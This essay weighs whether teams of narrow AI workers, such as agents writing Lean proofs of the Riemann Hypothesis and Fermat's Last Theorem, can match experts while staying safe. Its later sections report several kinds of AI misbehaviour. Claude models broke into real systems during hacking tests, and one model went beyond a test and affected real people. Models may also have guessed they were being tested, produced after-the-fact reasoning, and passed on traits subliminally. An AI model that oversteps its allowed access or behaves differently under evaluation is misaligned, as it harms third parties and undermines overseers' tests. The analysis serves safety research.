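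This is the best evidence so far that a very large team can find something new. It is hard to say how narrow the workers were, because the agents shared a partial result and a digest of each other's insights, which gave them much more than a page to work from. The source of some of the insight is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, has questioned whether their private sessions with OpenAI's programming agent informed the company's work. If they did, the agents had help from people who had thought about the problem for a long time.

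OpenAI also released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt, so AI often doesn't need an expert to guide it step by step. But a single prompt can start a long search by one agent or a large team of agents, and only a record of that search would show whether any one agent understood the whole problem.

### Small teams, distant colleagues and first attempts

Studies of ordinary science give weaker evidence, but about many more discoveries. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They measured how far each one displaced earlier work, using later citations:

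D = (nᵢ − nⱼ)/(nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

Here nᵢ is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its sources, nⱼ is the number that cite both, and nₖ is the number that cite only the sources. If these numbers are 40, 20 and 40, D is 0.2. As teams grew from one person to 50, the D of their papers fell by about 70 percentiles. Small teams more often opened up new directions, while large teams tended to develop existing ones.

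In *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (2023), Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu applied a similar measure to 20 million papers and 4 million patents. Teams spread across several places were less likely to make breakthroughs than teams in one place. Distant colleagues mostly worked together on late-stage technical tasks. They were less likely to conceive ideas or design the research together, which Lin, Frey and Wu attribute to the tacit knowledge this requires.

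These findings fit the idea that deep insight needs close contact, but the measure also depends on how many sources a paper lists. Suppose the paper in the example had listed more sources, and 60 more later works cited one of those sources but not the paper. D would fall from 0.2 to 0.125, though the paper's ideas hadn't changed. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that growing reference lists have distorted the results in this way. They reanalysed the relationship between D and team size and found that it was very small and changed direction at about eight authors. People also choose their teams to suit their projects. A physicist who wants to build a detector needs many colleagues, and detectors often test theories somebody else proposed.

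Individual AI workers have their own weaknesses in research. In November 2026, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

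Dividing the work might help with some of this, since a team can require several different attempts. But somebody still has to recognise the best one, and a team of models that prefer their own work may choose badly. In mathematics a computer can reject a bad proof, whereas Epoch AI's staff had to grade the models' reports by hand. So the success of large teams in mathematics may not carry over to research that lacks an automatic check.

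### Checking a proof piece by piece

People have long divided the checking of proofs, sometimes with poor results. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of symmetry, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. Its proof takes up more than 10,000 pages in about 500 articles by around 100 authors. Daniel Gorenstein, who had planned much of the work, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete. He believed a colleague had finished the case of quasithin groups, but the manuscript had gaps. Aschbacher and Smith completed that case in 2004, in about 1,200 pages.

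Lean, a programming language for mathematics, prevents this kind of mistake. A program called a kernel checks that every step follows from earlier steps or from the axioms. It can check each theorem separately, using only the statements of the theorems that its proof relies on. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the kernel accepted all 175,187 files of Alpöge's proof. An independent checker verified the whole proof in three and a quarter minutes by dividing the work among 64 threads. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the day after its release and confirmed that it proves the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean proofs.

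Checking is therefore the job that people and computers have most clearly done in pieces. None of the pieces needs tacit knowledge, because Lean requires every assumption to be stated. A theorem in Lean can't depend on a condition missing from its statement, whereas a brief description of MCAS at Boeing could omit the fact that made the system dangerous.

Writing such a proof takes more skill than checking it, and agents can divide that work too. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years proving Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. After a reviewer exposed a gap in the proof in 1993, he took another year to repair it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor, by returning to an approach he had discarded. In 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof of the theorem in Lean in 11 days. They did not have to discover the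 proof, because they followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument.

Anthropic says the agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project. They succeeded once they used a shared chart linking each theorem to those it depended on. Agents could use the chart to choose what to prove next, and could also search plain-English descriptions for theorems to reuse. They proved 30,300 theorems and produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 198,000 per theorem. A person occasionally told them what to prioritise. This is strong evidence that a shared representation can keep a large project coordinated, at least when somebody else has supplied the main argument.

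A computer check also applies only to the argument it checked. Torres describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof about Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to the written proof that accompanied it. The result is proved, but anyone who reads the written proof is studying a different argument from the one Lean checked.

### Where understanding lives

The geometer William Thurston thought that mathematicians were mainly trying to help people understand mathematics. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he argued that much of this understanding lies in people's minds and in the communities they form, not in their papers. Two specialists might share the idea of a new proof in minutes. Explaining it to others in their field would take an hour-long talk, and a paper might run to 15 or 20 pages and take readers hours or days. In conversation, people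 can draw, gesture and stop when the listener looks lost.

The classification of finite simple groups supports this. Its articles will survive in libraries, but to follow the proof, a reader also needs to know which ones matter, how they fit together and which contain mistakes that experts have learned to work around. Stephen Ornes reported in *The Whole Universe Catalog* (2015) that the few people who understood the proof were growing old, and worried that it might become unreadable after they died. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had begun to write a simpler proof in one place. Gorenstein died in 1992, before the first volume came out, and the tenth appeared in 2023. About 100 people produced the first proof, but rewriting it for others to understand has depended on a handful who knew it well.

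Mathematicians still rely on conversation when AI has helped to write the proof. Tao (2026) had Buckmaster explain the main ideas of an earlier result on fluid equations by telephone, and found this a refreshing change from communicating through AI. When Alpöge released his proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked it and two other AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. A readable paper on the Euler equations ranked first and a rougher one on Navier–Stokes second. Alpöge's proof ranked last because it existed only in Lean, but Tao noted that mathematicians could at least ask its human author for help.

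The Riemann proof therefore shows that a proof can be complete and checked before mathematicians understand it. Alpöge understood some of it, since he had chosen the approach and could describe its main ideas. But he wrote that it contained far more mathematics than he had expected, and written versions ran to over 250,000 pages.

A proof that nobody else understands may slow a subject's progress. Thurston recalled that after he proved a series of theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, other mathematicians left the field. He had published the results in a style that gave newcomers little of the background they needed. On his next big project he worked harder to share ways of thinking, and other people went on to develop the subject. Tao (2026) warned in September that something similar could happen with fluid equations, since their great open problem was valuable mainly for the methods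 people might invent to solve it. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", which would reward people for explaining results as well as proving them.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the original proof, puts the proof's length at 17,374,215 lines. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that only one of the proof's files contained comments, and that the final argument took up only 6.6 per cent of the proof. The rest built the tools for it, many of them established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean.

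Volunteers tried to shorten the proof by automatically deleting whatever the final theorems didn't use. They could remove only about 8 per cent, and their version never compiled. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version they had rewritten with Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. A longer edition of about 300,000 lines includes explanations and a guide for human readers. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the compact edition proves the same theorems and passed every check.

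Narrow workers can easily delete unused parts of a proof, because each can see whether anything refers to the line in front of it. But most of the excess was in lines the proof used, so Sernau's team had to find shorter ways of doing the same things, which is easier for someone who can compare distant parts of a proof. Carlini's agents often duplicated each other's code. Duplication may also be why the Riemann proof became so long, but we can't tell from its length alone.

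The rewriting made the proof much more practical to study. Jay estimates that its 76,000 lines amount to fewer than 1,300 ordinary pages, and an ordinary computer can check them in an hour or two. But a short proof in Lean can still be hard to follow, and the compact edition has less explanation in order to keep it short.

People also began to divide the work of explanation. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the argument in 14 components. One group proves that a certain sum over primes stays small throughout long ranges of numbers. Another shows that a zero to the right of Riemann's line would make the sum too large somewhere in those ranges, so no such zero exists. A symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros on the left. Someone can learn the second part while taking the first on trust, and Lean can likewise check the second part with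 the first as an assumption.

Rubinstein went further with a 265-page guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems. Its second version, from 22 November, still took thirteen statements for granted. A different person could work through each statement, but would know only that the other twelve were true. To see why the proof works or adapt it to a new problem, someone would have to know how the thirteen statements depend on one another.

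### An example that is easy to check

Length isn't the only obstacle to understanding. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps whose output coordinates are polynomials in the input coordinates. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has an inverse that sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²). A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse.

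By July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. A reader can check such a counterexample by computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place, since no inverse could send that place back to both. Finding a counterexample is much harder. Even if every coefficient is limited to −1, 0 or 1, there are about 10⁸⁰ maps in three dimensions with polynomials of degree five or less.

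Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that people could verify the counterexample extremely quickly but were highly unlikely to have found it by brute force. He still thought it needed digesting. As with one of Ramanujan's formulas, checking it is easy but gives little idea of how anyone would think of it. A narrow worker could confirm the counterexample from a single page, but anyone who wanted to know where to look for others would need more than that.

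## Whether highly skilled narrow workers are still safe

Finding more counterexamples like the one to the Jacobian conjecture would take much of a mathematician's unwritten skill. Developers may be able to train narrow workers to have that skill, but people proposed narrow workers largely for safety, hoping that they couldn't easily make plans about the whole project and that people could test their inputs, read their steps and demonstrate their tasks. These hopes are more plausible for workers with the skill of an ordinary temp than for workers with the skill of an expert.

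The argument that skill defeats the purpose goes like this:

1. A scheme of narrow workers can match experts on hard problems only if each worker has an expert's unwritten skill.
2. A worker with that skill can often tell from its own piece what the whole project is.
3. Much of its reasoning happens where people can't read it.
4. Developers can produce such skill only by rewarding results, not by having the worker copy people on short tasks.
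5. Narrow workers are safer than one capable AI only because they don't know the wider project, leave readable steps and learn by copying people.
6. So a scheme of narrow workers that matches experts is no safer than one capable AI.

The claim that workers need skill seems right for discovery, but not for every job. The people in Lille improved their wheel without understanding it because they saw its speed after each attempt, and agents solved the Tower of Hanoi because somebody had supplied the method. The claim doesn't apply to schemes that only check proofs or carry out known procedures.

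### Guessing the project from a page

A tunnel engineer who is asked how far a clay street will sink above a six-metre tunnel will probably suspect that the tunnel is for a railway. Suppose the engineer can think of 32 equally likely projects, and each detail in the question is twice as likely to appear under the true project as under any other. If the details are independent, each one doubles the odds on the true project, which start at 1 to 31. Five details bring them to 32 to 31, slightly better than even, and ten bring them to 1,024 to 31, or about 97 per cent. A beginner would just look up the formula, and would learn nothing about the project from the same details because he doesn't know which details go with which projects.

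Removing details would make guessing harder, but the engineer may need those details to answer well. Keeping the other pages from a worker may not help either if the worker has trained on them.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model could work out a fact that no single training document contained. They gave five cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to predict each one's distance and direction from known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. A single distance only places the unknown city somewhere on a circle, so the model had to combine examples. After training on about 5,000 examples per city, ten models named the right city 56 per cent of the time on average. The models answered without the examples in their prompts and without writing out any reasoning.

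In another task, the models trained on single tosses of biased coins. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell, with 90 per cent confidence, a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time. Treutlein and colleagues could tell which coin each model had trained on from the probabilities it later gave, in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all eight for GPT-4.

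This matters for iterated amplification because its agent trains on many small questions and their answers. Each copy of the agent keeps no information from one page when it moves to the next, but training combines what was on all the pages in one set of weights.

The models were unreliable on harder tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time probably couldn't do this in situations that mattered for safety. The training data was also much tidier than questions from a real project would be. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them, and both models are now very old.

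A correct guess isn't harmful in itself. If more of the people who worked on the 737 MAX had figured out what MCAS could do, they might have prevented two crashes. A skilled worker with a false picture of its situation can be more dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access to the open internet.

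Anthropic looked for similar cases in about 481 million records of its models' work. A first scan found 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other cases as serious. Most of the 481 million sessions gave the model no opportunity to do harm, so four in 481 million is not the chance that a model will do harm when it has one.

### Testing short questions

Testers can still search short inputs in advance, however skilled the worker is. If they try m random questions and find no harmful answer, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3/m of all such questions would produce one, or three in 100 million if they try 100 million. But an expert needs longer messages to use her skill. There are about 10³⁰ possible 38-word messages, so at that rate up to about 3 × 10²² of them could still produce harmful answers.

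The calculation also assumes that workers behave the same in tests as in real work. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, warned in a review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 that the model may have made some safety test results less reliable by guessing that it was being tested. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such guessing may be more common than the company believes.

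If narrow inputs are short enough, they can make even a skilled worker easier to test. The question "How long is the tunnel?" looks the same in a test as in a real project, while a full page may contain odd names or figures that reveal that it is a test.

### Reasoning that nobody wrote down

Narrow workers without much skill have to put nearly every step into words, while skilled workers can take bigger steps, which leaves people less to inspect. Christiano's way of translating a sentence would leave hundreds of answers to inspect, but a fluent translator leaves only the translation.

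The reasoning an AI model writes out before it answers may omit what decided the answer. Treutlein's models named Paris without writing any steps, so nobody could have read how they worked it out. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raised a related worry about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, that harmful reasoning might be "instinctual" and not show up in evaluations.

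Training that rewards a model for reasoning that looks good could also lead it to make up its reasoning after reaching an answer, as a pupil might do a sum in her head and then invent the working to get marks. Mowshowitz highlights in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic exposed its models' written reasoning to this kind of grading pressure "quite a lot". That doesn't prove the reasoning became misleading, but it makes the reasoning weaker evidence of how a model reached its answer.

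People can still read the messages between skilled workers, as long as the workers send text rather than their internal states. Readers learn more from these messages when each worker takes only a small step, because they can then find the step that went wrong, even among a thousand. When three experts each make one large judgement, a reader may learn only that they disagreed.

### Learning from results or from other models

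Developers can produce deep skill without rewarding results. Translation models, for example, learned a good deal by copying people's translations. But copying people can't easily give a model a skill that nobody has, and models may need such skills to make discoveries. Rewarding results can produce these skills, at least where a computer can check the results, as it can with proofs.

Short tasks help here too. If training rewards a worker for what it achieves in fifteen minutes, it gives no direct reward for a plan that would bring results next year. But in practice companies train one general model and then give copies of it narrow jobs. The agents that wrote Carlini's compiler started their first small task with everything Claude Opus 4.6 had learned from tasks of any length, and working in short sessions doesn't remove habits learned earlier.

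Copying has a problem of its own when the model copies another model, as it largely does in iterated amplification. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

1. They told one copy of a model that it loved a certain animal.
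2. They had it continue lists of three-digit numbers and threw out any reply that contained anything else.
3. They trained a second copy on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. They asked the second copy questions such as what its favourite animal was.

One copy of a model was instructed to love wolves, and a second copy was trained on numbers the first had produced, without ever seeing that instruction. Before training, 8.9 per cent of the second copy's answers mentioned wolves. After training, up to 50.4 per cent did when it had its usual opening instruction. If this happened with a more serious trait, someone could check every training example, find nothing wrong and still train a bad worker.

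Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile, however. When they left out the opening instruction that had come before every training example, the figure for wolves fell to about 13 per cent. The effect also depended on LoRA, a cheap way of training that freezes a model's weights, W₀, and learns a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are two thin tables of numbers, r is the length of their shorter side, and α sets the size of the correction. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights, r = 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Nief and colleagues found that the trait passed on best at intermediate values of r, which differed from animal to animal, and that it did not pass on at all when they trained all the weights.

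Their results make it less likely that traits routinely spread this way, but don't rule it out, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains those models for customers. Both groups changed the second model's weights, so neither showed that a worker could pick up a trait just by reading a colleague's note.

### Skill without long-range goals

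A skilled worker that has guessed the project, reasons in ways nobody can read and has learned from results might still have no goal of interfering. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects advanced AI to be a large collection of services, each of which performs tasks that people want done. He argues that people are wrong to picture it as a mind with goals of its own. He gives translation as an example of a service that could be both superhuman and safe. A translator improves by knowing about law, chemistry and local politics, but its task is still to translate the text it is given. Drexler concludes that developers can limit what a system works on without limiting what it knows.

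He also distinguishes competence from learning. A human planner can't help learning from each project, but a developer can supply a trained model that stops learning when it starts work. He accepts that people may never be able to understand the inner workings of such models, but argues that they can still restrict the information and resources that go in and out. For example, a worker can't spend the city's money without access to its bank account, however clever the worker is.

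Limits on time, memory and access don't depend on narrow workers being ignorant, readable or trained by copying. This is a strong reply to the claim that narrow workers are safer only because of those three traits. A worker that has guessed the whole transport plan still has only fifteen minutes and can send only one short answer. It would need other workers to join in to steer the plan over several months.

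However, copies of one model may not need to arrange this. Two friends who lose each other in a strange city may both go to the main station without having agreed to, and identical copies would probably think alike more often than friends do.

They could also distort a result without planning to. Suppose 50 workers each estimate the cost of an equally expensive part of a tunnel. If their errors are independent and typically 10 per cent, the errors will largely cancel out, leaving the total off by about 10/√50, or 1.4 per cent. But if training has made every copy guess 3 per cent too high, the total will be 3 per cent too high however many workers there are. That could reverse a close decision between two designs, and no single estimate would look suspicious. Limiting the workers' time and memory would not correct this shared error, but adding estimates from a differently trained model might.

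Drexler says that his approach reduces the problem of controlling AI agents but doesn't solve it, and that systems trained by trial and error could still be dangerous. He also thinks people need to study the conditions under which a group of services might start to behave like one agent.

### A narrow task without a narrow boundary

A skilled worker can do harm without having long-range goals. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 attempts, it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

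The task was narrow and had a clear end. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and the earlier ones partly to poor security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task".

This counts against relying on narrow tasks alone, but it fits Drexler's point about boundaries. A model without internet access could not have reached those people, whatever it tried. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. The 21 per cent comes from one kind of hacking challenge with safeguards turned off, so it isn't an estimate of how often a model would overstep while forecasting passenger numbers.

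The argument that skill defeats the purpose is therefore too strong. Skill does weaken the protection that comes from ignorance, readable steps and training by imitation. It doesn't remove limits on access, but people have to enforce those limits because a small task won't reliably keep a worker within them.

### Safe mainly because of what they can't do

In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against people's intentions was low. One of its main claims was that the models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to act without people noticing.

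In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

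Jurkovic and colleagues based this fairly brief review only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but removed nothing.

If models are safe mainly because there is a lot they can't do, then making them more skilled removes some of that safety. This is a problem for any plan to make up for workers' narrowness by making each one an expert. But the review covered models in ordinary use, many of which are given far more than a page to work with. It doesn't show how much safety strict limits on each worker would add, and those limits would matter more as the models improved.

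The models may already be close to the point where their limited ability is no longer reassuring. In October 2025, METR's confidence in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also rested partly on what they couldn't do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, looked at the danger that AI could speed up AI research too much. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
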